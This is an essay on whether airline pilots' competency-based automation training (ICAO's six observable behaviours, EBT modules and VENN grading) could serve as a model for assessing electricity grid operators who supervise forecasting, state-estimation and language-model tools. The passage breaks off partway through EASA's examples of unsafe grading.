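# The airline pilot's automation competency as a model for training electricity grid operators

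## Pilots, grid operators and the software they supervise

Airline pilots spend much of a flight supervising automation. The autopilot and the flight management system (the onboard computer that holds the route) steer the aeroplane, while the crew program them, watch the result and take over when something goes wrong. At airlines with competency-based programmes, instructors grade pilots on this work in a simulator, against a published list of six behaviours. They are grading a competency, which is a dimension of job performance, such as communication, that an assessor judges from what a person does across many different tasks. This one is officially called "Aeroplane Flight Path Management, automation", shortened here to "automation competency".

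Like airline pilots, electricity grid operators supervise software. Most of it consists of decision-support tools, which estimate, forecast, warn or recommend but leave the action to the operator. In North America, at least, operator training rules start from lists of tasks. Could an instructor instead grade an operator on supervising these tools, much as an airline instructor grades a pilot on managing an autopilot?

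Pilots often get faster feedback on their use of automation than grid operators do. An autopilot moves the aeroplane, so a pilot who has set it up badly will often see the altitude or heading drift within seconds. A decision-support tool does not control equipment, so an operator who wrongly believes a forecast may not find out for hours, and may never find out if demand happens to stay low that evening. This difference gives some reason to doubt that the aviation method would transfer unchanged. It also makes the method more attractive, because ordinary work on the grid gives operators so little feedback on how well they judge their tools.

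### What a system operator does on shift

A system operator works in a control room, monitoring and controlling the transmission grid in real time. This grid is the high-voltage network between power stations and local distribution lines. Generation has to match consumption from moment to moment. When consumption exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe). Automatic controls correct small deviations, and relays disconnect a faulty line faster than any person could react, so the operator handles slower tasks that need judgement.

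A shift usually starts with a handover covering which lines are out for maintenance, which power stations have trouble and what weather is coming. After that, the operator mostly monitors the grid and talks on the phone. When a maintenance crew wants a line out of service, the operator checks that the neighbouring lines can carry its share of the power, then directs the switching step by step while the person at the other end repeats back each instruction. If a line approaches its limit, the operator can ask one power station to produce more and another less, or open and close circuit breakers to redirect the flow. The last resort is load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest supplied.

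In the United States, organisations called reliability coordinators have final authority over the grid's reliability. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) counts about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the country, which take in data from substations every few seconds. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's load, with some 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Operators cannot keep track of a network that size by reading meters, so they monitor it through software.

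### The tools, and how far the new ones have got

Alarm processing is one of the established tools. Sensors send measurements and breaker positions to the control room, and the software raises an alarm when a value crosses a limit or a breaker changes position. A single storm can set off hundreds of alarms in a few minutes, many of them caused by the same fault, so the software also groups and ranks them. The most dangerous failure is for the software to stop without the operators noticing, because a screen with no alarms looks the same as it does when the grid is healthy.

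State estimation computes the condition of the whole grid from measurements that are incomplete and slightly wrong. In its textbook form the software searches for the state $x$ (the voltage at every point in the network) that minimises

$$J(x)=\sum_i \frac{(z_i-h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $z_i$ is the reading of meter $i$, $h_i(x)$ is what that meter ought to read if the grid were in state $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's typical error. Precise meters therefore count for more than sloppy ones.

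Suppose power enters a substation on line A and leaves on lines B and C. The meters read 200, 120 and 86 megawatts, which cannot all be right, because 120 and 86 make 206. If the meters are equally trustworthy and losses are ignored, the estimator spreads the mismatch evenly and returns 202, 118 and 84. If the meter on line C fails and reads zero, the estimator returns about 173, 147 and 27, all badly off. The size of the corrections shows that something is wrong, but three meters are too few to identify the faulty one. Real networks have many more meters than the calculation needs, and the software uses the surplus to find and discard bad readings. It can still fail, particularly if its record of which lines are in service is wrong.

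Contingency analysis uses the estimated state of the grid to test what would happen if a line or generator were lost. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 600 megawatts and can each bear 1,000. Both are within limits, but if one trips, the other must carry roughly 1,200 megawatts and overloads. The tool flags the problem while both lines are working, so the operator can reduce the flow in advance. Since the calculation starts from the state estimate, an error in the estimate can make the warnings wrong too.

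Grid operators use forecasts of how much electricity people will use this evening and how much wind and sun there will be. Much of the machine learning that grid organisations have adopted so far is for forecasting. By August 2025 ERCOT had deployed two machine-learning tools, one to forecast the charge held in the state's batteries and the other to forecast the demand of large flexible loads. They forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with an update every hour. An ensemble averages the forecasts of seven kinds of model, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging usually makes a forecast steadier, but anyone who sees only the average cannot tell whether the seven models agreed.

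Language-model assistants are at an earlier stage. In 2025 California ISO, which runs the grid for most of California, began piloting one with the software company Open Access Technology International to help manage requests for planned maintenance on grid equipment. The company's engineers trained the models on past outages and operating procedures and wrote synthetic test cases for them. By July, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, grid operators were testing four AI agents one at a time, and the project aimed to have the system available to them by December. The team wanted to check the agents before combining them because such systems can hallucinate, or produce fluent statements that are false. California ISO's *2025 Year in Review* still called the project a pilot. Planned maintenance is a good place to start because there is normally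 time to check an answer before anyone switches any equipment.

A tool that would recommend actions on the live network is still only planned. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced a project to develop one with Siemens Energy, the Orlando Utilities Commission, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Virginia. The trade magazine POWER reported that the software is meant to generate safe switching options and rank them by risk, technical constraints and operators' preferences, with a human reviewing every recommendation before anyone acts on it. The funding covers a first phase, in which the partners will build an open-source prototype and test it against conventional calculation methods.

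Research laboratories are working on related assistants. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) announced in July that it would evaluate AI tools with Amazon Web Services at its Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center, a simulated control room. Choi and colleagues present their language-model assistant, eGridGPT, as a research initiative. ERCOT lists language models that would advise operators in an emergency, for instance on load shedding, only as a potential use.

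The case for such tools rests partly on speed and volume. Todd Hay, an engineer at PNNL, argued in the July announcement, which AZoM reprinted, that people cannot keep up with how fast data centres change their demand, and that operators need software to sort the data so they can make informed decisions. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory told the Department of Energy's summit that a grid can have billions of plausible future scenarios, while operators analyse a handful. Hamann has an interest in this argument because his teams build models meant to close that gap, but ERCOT reports a milder version of the same problem. One of its optimisation calculations takes so long that staff have to limit what they study in real time.

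How a utility acquires an AI tool affects what its users know about it. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (transmission and distribution), describe utilities building models themselves, buying products with models built in, or installing devices that contain them, such as smart meters. Large utilities can test several tools on their own testbeds, while small ones often buy a finished product and lack the bargaining power to have it changed. Stewart and colleagues also found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector, and they doubt that standards will keep pace with adoption. If they are right, operators' own judgement of these tools will be one of the main safeguards for some time.

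### Two ways reliance goes wrong

Reliance means acting on a tool's output. It is well calibrated when the operator accepts sound output and rejects faulty output. Operators can rely on a tool too much or too little.

An operator can accept faulty output. For example, a demand forecast might draw on a weather feed that stopped updating at noon. The forecast shows a mild evening, but the temperature is falling fast. The operator has found the forecast reliable for months and does not ask for an extra power station to start. By six o'clock the grid is short of generation. The operator could have noticed the fault by comparing the forecast with another screen.

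An operator can also reject correct output. Suppose a bad meter has caused three false warnings from the contingency analysis this week. On Friday the analysis shows that losing one line would overload another. The operator assumes this warning is false too and dismisses it. An hour later the first line trips and the second overloads.

Both mistakes are hard to catch by counting results. If a tool makes 200 recommendations in a month and two are faulty, an operator who accepts everything makes the right call 198 times, or 99%. A more careful colleague who catches both faults but also rejects five good recommendations is right 195 times, or 97.5%. The uncritical operator scores higher, even though one of the two faults might have been serious. In a simulator, instructors can avoid this problem by planting a deliberate fault in the tool's output, known as a seeded error, and watching how the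 operator responds.

By the same arithmetic, acceptance is a poor measure of success. According to POWER, the Siemens Energy project set out to prove that AI can give faster recommendations that operators will accept. Operators might well accept more recommendations from a tool that ranks its options partly by their preferences, even if the recommendations were no better.

The industry shows signs of both problems, though these are observations and don't measure how often operators err. ERCOT notes that power-system experts can be reluctant to trust machine-learning recommendations whose workings they cannot follow. Stewart and colleagues worry that dependence on AI could condition people not to understand the system beneath it. ERCOT also reports that most price anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous input data, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months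 under its rule-based checks. This happened in market validation rather than at the control desk, but control-room software also depends on input data.

### Qualified on a task, assessed on a competency

A person qualifies on a task by showing that they can do it. If a grid operator's task is to run a contingency study and report the result, for example, an instructor watches the operator load the current state, select the lines to test, run the program and read off the overloads, and then signs the record. The standard is clear, two instructors will probably agree on whether the operator met it, and an employer can prove to an auditor that everyone on shift has met it.

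The signature does not show how the operator will use contingency results on a difficult night when nobody has asked for a study. They may or may not notice that the state estimate is twenty minutes old, or call a neighbouring control room when the result looks odd. To find out, an assessor has to watch the operator in several different situations, such as a storm, a planned outage and an ordinary morning, and look for the same habits in each.

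The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, defines competency in a way that fits this second approach. IATA's *Competency-Based Training and Assessment (CBTA) Expansion within the Aviation System* gives ICAO's definition, in which a competency is a dimension of human performance "used to reliably predict successful performance on the job" and is shown through behaviours that draw on knowledge, skills and attitudes under specified conditions. An observable behaviour is a listed action of this kind that an assessor can see or hear.

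A task list could include "check the age of the state estimate", and perhaps it should. But an operator who knows the check is on the test will know to do it then, so passing doesn't show whether they would do it unprompted in the middle of something else. The drawback of the competency approach is that assessors have to use their judgment, and they can differ. The definition of a competency also includes the phrase "reliably predict", a claim that needs separate evidence. An international body's adoption of a list of sensible behaviours does not show that the list predicts safe work.

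### How competency-based training entered aviation

Competency-based training and assessment (CBTA) is training designed and judged by stated competencies instead of by hours or a list of exercises. In aviation it grew out of a concern with human factors. From the 1970s the industry promoted courses in crew cooperation, and simulator sessions in which crews practised it on a realistic flight. According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, the first licence to comply with CBTA was the multi-crew pilot licence, for which ICAO published standards in 2006. The competencies for pilots followed between 2008 and 2013. The nine competencies, one of which is automation, cover both flying skills and crew skills such as workload management and decision making. ICAO extended CBTA principles to all licensing and airline training in 2020.

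The pilot list came from the design of evidence-based training (EBT), the form of CBTA for airline pilots' recurrent training. Qualified airline pilots return to a simulator regularly, commonly every six months, to practise and to show that they are still competent. In a traditional session, they work through set exercises, such as an engine failure on take-off, and an examiner decides whether they flew each one within limits. EBT's designers analysed safety and training data from around the world to decide which topics pilots should cover and how often. ICAO published its EBT manual in 2013, and the European Commission adopted baseline requirements in December 2020.

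IATA writes that the industry has come to see CBTA as better than training by tasks or hours. IATA advocates for CBTA and led the work on the matching competencies for instructors, so its statement shows what the airlines' association believes but doesn't settle whether the training works. CBTA clearly changes what an instructor looks at, though. In an EBT session, a captain might face a late change of runway, an unreliable instrument and a diversion to another airport. The instructor grades the automation competency on how the captain handled the automation in all three.

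## The airline pilot's automation competency and its six observable behaviours

ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Training* (2020), which trainers usually call Doc 9868, describes the automation competency as "Controls the flight path through automation". It lists six observable behaviours, numbered 3.1 to 3.6, that instructors can use to grade pilots. ICAO recommends the list to its member states, but each state decides whether to enforce it, and an airline that adopts it has to fit it to its own aircraft and procedures. The US regulator has yet to fully endorse the approach, according to FlightGlobal's *FAA to study 'competency-based' pilot training methods*.

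This third edition took effect in November 2020. The only later change it lists, for November 2022, concerns remotely piloted aircraft. IATA's *Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026) gives the six behaviours in the same words, and its training examples are based on the latest ICAO provisions, so later amendments have probably not changed the behaviours.

### The six behaviours during a descent

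Behaviour 3.1 is using the guidance and automation that suit the conditions. IATA's example of an error under this behaviour is selecting a descent angle instead of a descent rate. On some aircraft one knob sets either, depending on a switch. If an air traffic controller asks for a descent of 1,500 feet a minute, a pilot who leaves the switch on angle and dials in three degrees will descend at only about 1,100 feet a minute at 210 knots. The rate falls further as the aircraft slows.

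Behaviour 3.2 is noticing that the aeroplane is leaving its intended path and responding. For example, a crew entering a new arrival route might drop a waypoint by mistake, so the aeroplane starts a left turn where the chart shows a right one. A pilot watching the map display would see the turn and steer back.

Behaviour 3.3 is managing the flight path safely and efficiently. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every thousand feet of descent, so an aeroplane at 36,000 feet should begin descending about 108 nautical miles from its destination, or earlier with a tailwind. A crew that starts late has to descend more steeply or use the speed brakes.

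Behaviour 3.4 is staying on the flight path while dealing with other tasks and distractions. For example, the cabin crew may call about a sick passenger just as the controller issues a new altitude. The pilots show the behaviour if one takes the call while the other sets the altitude, but not if the pilot talking to the controller absent-mindedly sets the wrong value.

Behaviour 3.5 is choosing the right level and mode of automation in good time. "Level" means how much of the flying the pilots hand over. At the highest level, which Airbus calls managed guidance, the flight management system takes its targets from the stored route. At the next level down, selected guidance, the pilots dial in a heading, speed and altitude for the autopilot to follow. Below that, they fly by hand. If the runway changes ten miles out, reprogramming the flight management system can keep both pilots looking down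 when they should be watching the approach, so dialling in headings may be better.

Behaviour 3.6 is monitoring the automation itself, including the moments when a mode engages or changes on its own.

ICAO notes that the behaviours are in no order of priority and that an airline may add others. Each behaviour also has an unstated criterion, such as "accurately" or "correctly", so an instructor can't grade from the list alone. For example, "monitors automation" doesn't specify how closely or how soon.

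### What a mode is, and how it can change by itself

A mode is a setting that determines what the autopilot or automatic throttle holds or aims for. In heading mode the autopilot holds a compass direction, in vertical-speed mode it holds a rate of climb or descent, and in altitude-capture mode it levels the aeroplane off at the altitude the pilots have selected. Pilots choose some modes directly. They can also arm a mode so that it engages by itself when the aeroplane meets a condition, such as coming close to the selected altitude. A strip on the main flight display, the flight mode annunciator, shows which modes are active and which are armed.

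Automatic mode changes cause much of the trouble. Suppose an aeroplane is climbing to 20,000 feet at 1,000 feet a minute, and by 19,600 feet the autopilot has already switched to altitude capture. The controller then tells the crew to stop at 19,000 feet, and a pilot selects the new altitude. On some aircraft this cancels the capture, and the autopilot reverts to vertical-speed mode, holding the rate of climb the aeroplane had at that moment. Because the selected altitude is now below the aeroplane, the autopilot has no altitude to capture and the climb continues. In under a minute and a half the aeroplane reaches 21,000 feet, where another aircraft may be cruising, with 19,000 still selected on the dial.

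A pilot who reads the annunciator sees "vertical speed" where "capture" should be and can act at once. This is behaviour 3.6, which IATA illustrates with almost the same mix-up. A pilot who watches only the altimeter finds out later, when the aeroplane climbs through 20,000 feet, which is behaviour 3.2. Both pilots correct the deviation, but the one who understands the mode has more time to do it.

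Most of what is specific to automation is therefore in choosing the level and mode (3.5) and monitoring the modes (3.6). Detecting deviations, flying efficiently and coping with distractions (3.2 to 3.4) concern where the aeroplane is going, whether a pilot or the automation is steering. Behaviour 3.1 is somewhere in between, since it is more about choosing equipment than monitoring it.

These behaviours are hard to call observable because ICAO defines monitoring as "a cognitive process to compare an actual to an expected state", which an instructor can't see. Cockpit procedure makes some of it audible. Airbus tells its crews to monitor, announce, confirm and understand the annunciator at all times, so an instructor can hear a pilot call out each change. But a pilot can also recite the display without thinking about it, so the call is fairly weak evidence of monitoring until something unexpected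 appears on the display and the pilot has to respond.

### Nearly the same list for flying by hand

ICAO has a separate competency for manual control, with seven behaviours. Five of them have a close match on the automation list.

| Automation | Manual control | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Use suitable guidance and automation | 4.6 Use suitable guidance | The manual version omits "automation" |
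| 3.2 Detect deviations and act | 4.2 Detect deviations and act | Identical wording |
| 3.3 Manage the path safely and efficiently | 4.4 Manage the path safely and efficiently | Identical wording |
| 3.4 Hold the path despite distractions | 4.5 Hold the path despite distractions | One refers to automation, the other to manual flight |
| 3.5 Choose the level and mode in good time | No match | |
| 3.6 Monitor automation and its mode changes | 4.7 Monitor guidance and its mode changes | The manual version covers flight guidance systems |
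| No match | 4.1 Control the aircraft accurately and smoothly | |
| No match | 4.3 Fly by attitude, speed and thrust | |

Choosing the level and mode is the only behaviour unique to the automation list. Mode monitoring appears on both lists because modes still apply when the pilot takes the controls. The flight director, a pair of bars or a similar cue on the main display, continues to show the pilot where to steer, based on whichever mode is active.

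The flight director is probably the cockpit instrument most useful for thinking about grid operators. It gives recommendations that the pilot carries out by hand, just as a system operator acts on the recommendations of a decision-support tool. IATA's example of an error under behaviour 4.7 is a pilot flying by hand who follows the flight director after it has reverted to vertical-speed mode, when the aeroplane should have been levelling off. The pilot's mistake is to act on bad advice. The closest cockpit match for a grid operator's problem therefore occurs in manual flight, which a reader looking for examples of automation might overlook.

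### Where the checking of information sits

Neither list covers whether the information entered into the system is right. ICAO puts that behaviour, 7.4, "Validates the accuracy of information and checks for gross errors", under a different competency, situational awareness and management of information. If a first officer types a take-off weight of 56 tonnes instead of 65, the computer works out take-off speeds that are correct for 56 tonnes but too slow for the real aeroplane. The automation has worked correctly, and every mode on the display may be the expected one. A captain who thinks the speeds look low and checks the weight against the load sheet has shown behaviour 7.4.

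Some behaviours relevant to automation fall under other competencies. Seeking accurate information from appropriate sources (6.2) belongs to problem-solving and decision-making, and cross-checking actions (8.7) belongs to workload management. This division does little harm in a cockpit, because an instructor grades all the competencies and ICAO expects a competent pilot to show them together. It matters more if another industry adopts only one competency.

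Checking information isn't a priority in every pilot course either. IATA's 2026 paper sets out a model course on flight path management for pilots who already hold the right licence. It rates behaviour 7.4, which covers validating information, as not critical for the course because these pilots have already demonstrated it. That is a reasonable judgement about how to use simulator time. But in one of the course's exercises, the instructor plays a pilot who briefs the approach with a wrong altimeter pressure setting, an unsuitable safe altitude and unsuitable approach minima. A pressure setting that is ten hectopascals out makes the altimeter wrong by nearly 300 feet. A trainee who catches the error has surely validated information, yet the exercise doesn't mark behaviour 7.4 as critical.

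Checking inputs is a much larger part of a system operator's job than of a pilot's. The operator has no aeroplane to watch for drift, so a counterpart to behaviour 3.2 would give them little to monitor until the grid itself was in trouble. If a forecast uses out-of-date weather data, checking the input can reveal the fault while there is still time to start a slow power station. A control room that copied only the automation competency would adopt monitoring that depends on visible movement and omit the checking its operators most need.

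### From eight competencies to nine

ICAO's framework has eight pilot competencies and places "application of knowledge" beneath them. This term means that a pilot can recall and update what they know and use it in operation. ICAO doesn't count it as a competency, but airlines and training organisations must develop it, assess it and debrief trainees on it, and record at least each trainee's strengths, weaknesses and any remedial action. When a gap in knowledge affects one of the listed behaviours, the instructor also addresses it under the competency that behaviour belongs to.

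The European training programme counts knowledge as a ninth competency, with the code KNO. UK CAA's *AMC2 ORO.FC.232 EBT programme assessment and training topics*, the British version of the European table, has a column for it. IATA also counts knowledge as a ninth competency and gives it seven behaviours, including knowing the limits of the aircraft's systems and how they interact, knowing where to look things up, and showing an interest in learning. These bring the total from 66 behaviours to 73. IATA numbers them 0.1 to 0.7, which leaves ICAO's numbering unchanged.

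The change affects what an instructor can record. Suppose a pilot doesn't know that selecting a new altitude cancels the capture, and the aeroplane climbs past its clearance. With eight competencies, the instructor marks this under automation and notes the gap in knowledge behind it. With nine, the instructor can also mark it under knowledge. This makes the cause easier to find in the training records, which is useful if many pilots have the same gap. The drawback is that one mistake can lower two marks, which then look more independent than they are.

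### Fitting the list to one organisation

ICAO expects every organisation to produce an adapted competency model by fitting the generic list to its own equipment, standards and conditions. Course designers first write a training specification, which states the purpose of the training, the tasks it covers, the procedures, equipment and regulations that apply, and the kind of simulator needed. They then take four steps set out by ICAO.

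1. They select the competencies. Most organisations will end up with much the same set, and ICAO wants a clear and justifiable reason for adding or removing one.
2. They select the observable behaviours and reword them where local circumstances require it.
3. They set the standard, usually by reference to operating manuals, procedures and national rules.
4. They set the conditions, which include the complexity of the situation, the equipment, and how much help the instructor may give.

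A performance criterion combines a behaviour with its conditions and standard. An instructor can judge "monitors automation" only once a pilot has to do it in a particular aircraft and weather, to the airline's own procedures and without prompting. The licensing authority has to agree to the final model for an approved pilot course.

IATA applies this to its flight path course. For airline crews it keeps all nine competencies and requires "adequate" or better in each. Crews must meet this standard in a full-flight simulator of the highest grade, without help from the instructor, in a range of situations that balance one difficulty against another. For example, a crew might face a jammed stabiliser in clear weather with a light crosswind, or severe icing with only a trivial defect. For a private pilot in a single-engine aeroplane without an autopilot or flight guidance, IATA notes that the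 missing equipment affects which competencies and behaviours to select. Behaviours such as delegating tasks also do not apply to a beginner flying alone.

Designers still use the task list to pick the behaviours and write the syllabus, and trainees perform the tasks. But ICAO wants instructors to judge a trainee's competence against the adapted model. The tasks are what ICAO calls the "vehicle" for the assessment. A grid company could therefore keep its existing task lists and use them to build a competency model.

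The next step is to prepare the assessment plan and its tools, the most important of which here is the evidence guide. It gives practical examples of performance at the required standard, so that instructors interpret the performance criteria in the same way. In an invented example, an airline's entry for behaviour 3.6 might describe a pilot who calls out every mode change, notices within a few seconds when capture has failed to engage, and says so before touching anything. It might also describe a pilot who calls the changes correctly but has to be asked what they mean. ICAO adds that assessors should observe a person several times and in several contexts, and that they can use an oral assessment to explore what didn't come up in the simulator session.

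Even with a good guide, an instructor can't grade a behaviour that the pilot has no occasion to show. IATA separates behaviours that normal procedures require on every flight from those that depend on some condition. Using suitable automation, staying on the path despite distractions, and choosing the level and mode are in the first group. Detecting deviations and monitoring mode changes are in the second. A smooth session could therefore give an instructor almost nothing to grade on these two behaviours, and an inattentive pilot would look the same as an attentive one.

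IATA's solution is for the instructor to take a pilot's seat and make mistakes on purpose. In one exercise, the instructor descends in vertical-speed mode instead of the proper descent mode, so that the speed builds up, and at other points leaves out part of a mode call. The trainee in the other seat has to notice and step in. IATA wants the errors to be realistic and not gross. The method resembles the seeded error, except that a colleague makes the mistake and the software works as designed.

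### Automation management as a training topic

The instructor grades competencies, whereas a training topic is a subject that the simulator programme has to cover. One topic in the European programme is "automation management". Its purpose, according to the UK CAA, is effective control of the flight path through proficient and appropriate use of the automation, including monitoring, mode awareness and the flexibility to change modes. The topic also covers ways to limit four kinds of error: mishandling the autopilot and related systems, choosing the wrong mode, mishandling the flight management system, and using the autopilot when it isn't appropriate.

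Automation management has frequency A, the highest of three, in the table for the newest generation of jets. In evidence-based training, this means it comes up in every module, normally every six months. Rejected take-offs have frequency B and the emergency descent drill has frequency C, so airlines have to train automation management more often than some of the classic emergencies.

The desired outcomes begin with knowing how and when to use the systems, engaging and disengaging them correctly, keeping track of modes and reverting to a different mode when appropriate. The pilot should also anticipate that someone may mishandle the automation, recognise when this has happened, act if necessary, restore the correct state and deal with the consequences. This sequence would apply quite easily to a grid control room, because none of its steps is specific to flying.

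The table lists eighteen suggested scenarios. In several, a controller changes the plan at an awkward moment, for instance by amending the cleared altitude during capture or changing the runway late. Others combine automation with an engine failure, wind shear or a collision warning. In one, the automation fails to capture the last altitude before the final approach, ideally while the crew is busy configuring the aeroplane for landing.

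Most of these scenarios test whether the crew can manage working automation while conditions around it change. Only two begin with the automation failing or disconnecting, and none centres on a system that keeps running but gives a plausible wrong answer. The table lists events of that type under other topics. Unreliable airspeed is under manual aircraft control, and a loss of satellite navigation that makes the aeroplane's computed position drift is under crew skills. This makes sense in aviation, where the immediate response to bad airspeed data is to fly by pitch and thrust. But plausible wrong answers are the main hazard of a tool that only gives information, and the automation topic alone would give grid trainers few ready examples of them.

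### The evidence behind the competency

The pilot competencies were developed between 2008 and 2013, so later studies can't have prompted them. They addressed a much older worry. In a 1980 NASA paper that IATA cites, Wiener and Curry described boredom and complacency among pilots of automated aircraft. They also treated control and monitoring as separate dimensions of automation, meaning that a machine can take over either the flying or the monitoring. Most of a grid operator's tools automate monitoring.

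By the time the competencies appeared, there was also some survey and operational evidence. In a 2012 survey, the European regulator noted the risk that pilots who rely heavily on automation lose manual skill. In 2013 the FAA warned of an increase in manual handling errors, based on data from normal flights, incidents and accidents. ICAO records that loss of control in flight was the leading cause of deaths in commercial aviation between 2006 and 2010, and that deficient training contributed to most accidents involving an aeroplane upset. It attributes the 2013 rethinking of recurrent training to an industry-wide consensus.

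This is good evidence that pilots and automation were not working together well, but it is weaker evidence for this particular competency. ICAO responded to the studies of loss of control with new training in recovering from upsets, which is a different remedy. A finding that pilots monitor poorly doesn't show that six behaviours, or these six, are the right way to describe good monitoring.

More recent accident data fit the general concern. IATA counts 270 fatal accidents between 2005 and 2025, of which 108 involved loss of control and 63 controlled flight into terrain, together about 63%. The most common errors include wrong automation settings, mistakes in manual handling and failure to follow procedures. The most recent five years had 35 fatal accidents, seven from loss of control and six from controlled flight into terrain. Both flight path competencies were among those found deficient,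 but communication, leadership, problem-solving and situational awareness were deficient more often.

That last finding is a reason not to put too much weight on the automation competency alone. The figures are also limited because they cover only flights that ended badly. IATA estimates that pilots have automation engaged about 90 to 95% of the time, so it will be present in many accidents whether or not it contributed. Showing that poor automation management makes an accident more likely would require knowing how often crews make the same mistakes on uneventful flights.

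ICAO's own automation study, Circular 361, came out in 2024. It draws on accident and incident data, a review of policies and an analysis of research, and it identifies automation dependency as a continuing safety problem worldwide. The term covers pilots who accept what the automation does without adequately checking that it matches what they expect. IATA's summary of the study gives no counts or rates, and the concept makes them hard to produce. Nobody can measure dependency directly, so the study infers it from three kinds of sign:

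- indicators, such as poor monitoring of airspeed or altitude
- contributors, such as an airline policy that requires automation and offers few chances to fly by hand
- consequences, such as pilots who are reluctant to fly manually

Each of these has other possible causes. A tired or overloaded pilot also stops checking the airspeed, so counting that as dependency assumes part of what the study set out to show. The study is more convincing on the contributing factors, because an airline can read its own policy and change it.

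Based on the study, IATA recommends more manual flying, both in the simulator and on ordinary flights. Pilots who regularly fly by hand keep the skill to take over, and probably a better sense of what the automation should be doing. Grid operators can do this only to a limited extent, because nobody can run a contingency analysis of a large network by hand on a busy evening. An operator who doubts the result usually has to check it against other information.

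## How European rules grade the competency

An EU regulation allows an airline to replace the traditional checks with an EBT programme if its national aviation authority approves. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes "acceptable means of compliance", which describe one way to satisfy the regulation. An airline can use another way if it convinces its national authority that it is equivalent. The grading method is one of these means of compliance, so EASA recommends it but does not require it.

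The United Kingdom left this system at the end of 2020, two months before EASA issued its EBT material. British airlines now have the same choice under *ORO.FC.231 Evidence-based training*, a rule of the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). The CAA kept EASA's paragraph numbers, and its grading text matches the passages EASA quotes, but an amendment to one rule doesn't change the other. The grades and their consequences below follow the British text, while the advice to instructors comes from EASA.

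### Two days in the simulator

A module is one round of recurrent training, normally two days in a simulator. EASA's *AMC7 ORO.FC232 EBT programme assessment and training topics* (2021) requires pilots to complete at least two modules within twelve months, more than three months apart. The airline spreads the training topics over three years. For that period, EASA's *Oversight guidance for the transition to EBT Implementation (Baseline)* (2025) gives a notional 48 simulator hours per pilot and a minimum of 36. At two modules a year, 48 hours is eight per module.

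Each module has three phases. In the evaluation phase, the crew flies a realistic flight while the instructor watches. EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024), which is non-binding advice, describes this as a first look at each pilot's competencies, to find out what that pilot needs to train.

The manoeuvres training phase maintains handling skills, such as flying a go-around after an abandoned landing. It doesn't run in real time, so if a pilot flies the go-around badly, the instructor can put the simulated aeroplane back on the approach and have the pilot repeat the manoeuvre. Only a few competencies come up in this phase, typically procedures, automation and manual control, and the airline leaves the others blank on the form.

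In the scenario-based training phase, the crew flies further realistic scenarios and works on weaknesses identified in the evaluation. The instructor can coach or make deliberate errors from a pilot's seat, as in IATA's exercises. EASA explains that crews are usually more vigilant in a simulator than on an ordinary flight, so without such errors they get little realistic practice at catching mistakes.

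The instructor is not allowed to count those deliberate errors towards any grade. This separates teaching from assessment, but it also removes the most reliable opportunities for a pilot to demonstrate monitoring. The automation grade has to be based on whatever else happens in the scenario. If nothing in the scenario requires a competency, the instructor can enter "not observed". The airline can also take this as a sign that its scenario may need changing.

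Outside the simulator, an assessor also watches each pilot on the job, normally once a year, in what the rules call a line evaluation of competence.

### From notes to a grade

EASA recommends that instructors observe, record, classify and assess, in that order. During the session, the instructor writes short notes on what the pilots did notably well or below standard, without consulting the list of behaviours. Afterwards, often during the crew's coffee break, the instructor matches each note to a behaviour and a competency. The instructor then holds a debriefing of at least an hour, in which the pilots should do most of the talking, and grades them after it.

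The order matters because an instructor who settles on a grade early tends to look for evidence to support it. EASA lists this among the faults that authorities should check for when they inspect a programme, along with ticking off the behaviours one by one. In the CAA's *GM2 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training*, the behaviours "simply link the observed performance to the competency" and are not a checklist.

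Suppose a pilot calls out "vertical speed" when the mode changes but then does nothing for two minutes, although the aeroplane should be levelling off. An instructor using a checklist might tick "monitors automation" after hearing the call. An instructor taking notes would record both the call and the two minutes of inaction, and would then have to work out which behaviour was missing.

### The four dimensions of the VENN model

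The recommended method of grading, the VENN model, has four dimensions. The instructor considers the outcome, meaning how the crew's handling of threats and errors ended. A threat is something the crew did not cause, such as a storm or a late change of runway, and an error is the crew's own. The instructor also considers how many of the behaviours the pilot showed when the situation required them and how often. Together these indicate how well the pilot performed. The CAA's *AMC4 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training* sets out five grades:

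| Grade | Outcome | How well the pilot managed the automation | How many behaviours | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Enhanced safety, effectiveness and efficiency | In an exemplary manner | All or almost all | Always |
| 4 | Safe | Effectively | Most | Regularly |
| 3 | Safe | Adequately | Many | Regularly |
| 2 | Not unsafe | At the minimum acceptable level | Some | Occasionally |
| 1 | Unsafe | Ineffectively | Few or hardly any | Rarely |

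For each competency, the guidance expresses every row as a sentence called a word picture. At grade 3, the pilot managed the automation adequately by regularly showing many of the behaviours when required, and the operation was safe. At grade 2, the pilot only occasionally showed some of them, but without causing an unsafe situation. The sentences for communication or workload are almost identical apart from the verb. Nothing in the scale is specific to flying, so another industry could use it unchanged, though writing the behaviours would be harder.

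The scale is also vague. Grades 3 and 4 differ only in "many" against "most" and "adequately" against "effectively", and no percentages go with the words. The table presents "how well" as the sum of "how many" and "how often", although EASA tells instructors that they can't assess human behaviour mathematically. EASA has adjusted the wording of the top three grades after airlines reported that most grades fell between 3 and 4 and that instructors rarely gave a 5. The new wording may spread the grades out, but it makes grades from before and after the change harder to compare.

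The most consequential line is between 1 and 2, and it depends on the word "unsafe". EASA defines an unsafe situation as one that has led to an unacceptable reduction in safety margin, and gives examples to show what it means:

- A crew selects the wrong altitude but realises before the aeroplane reaches it. The grade for procedures can be 2, 3 or 4, depending on the rest of the session.
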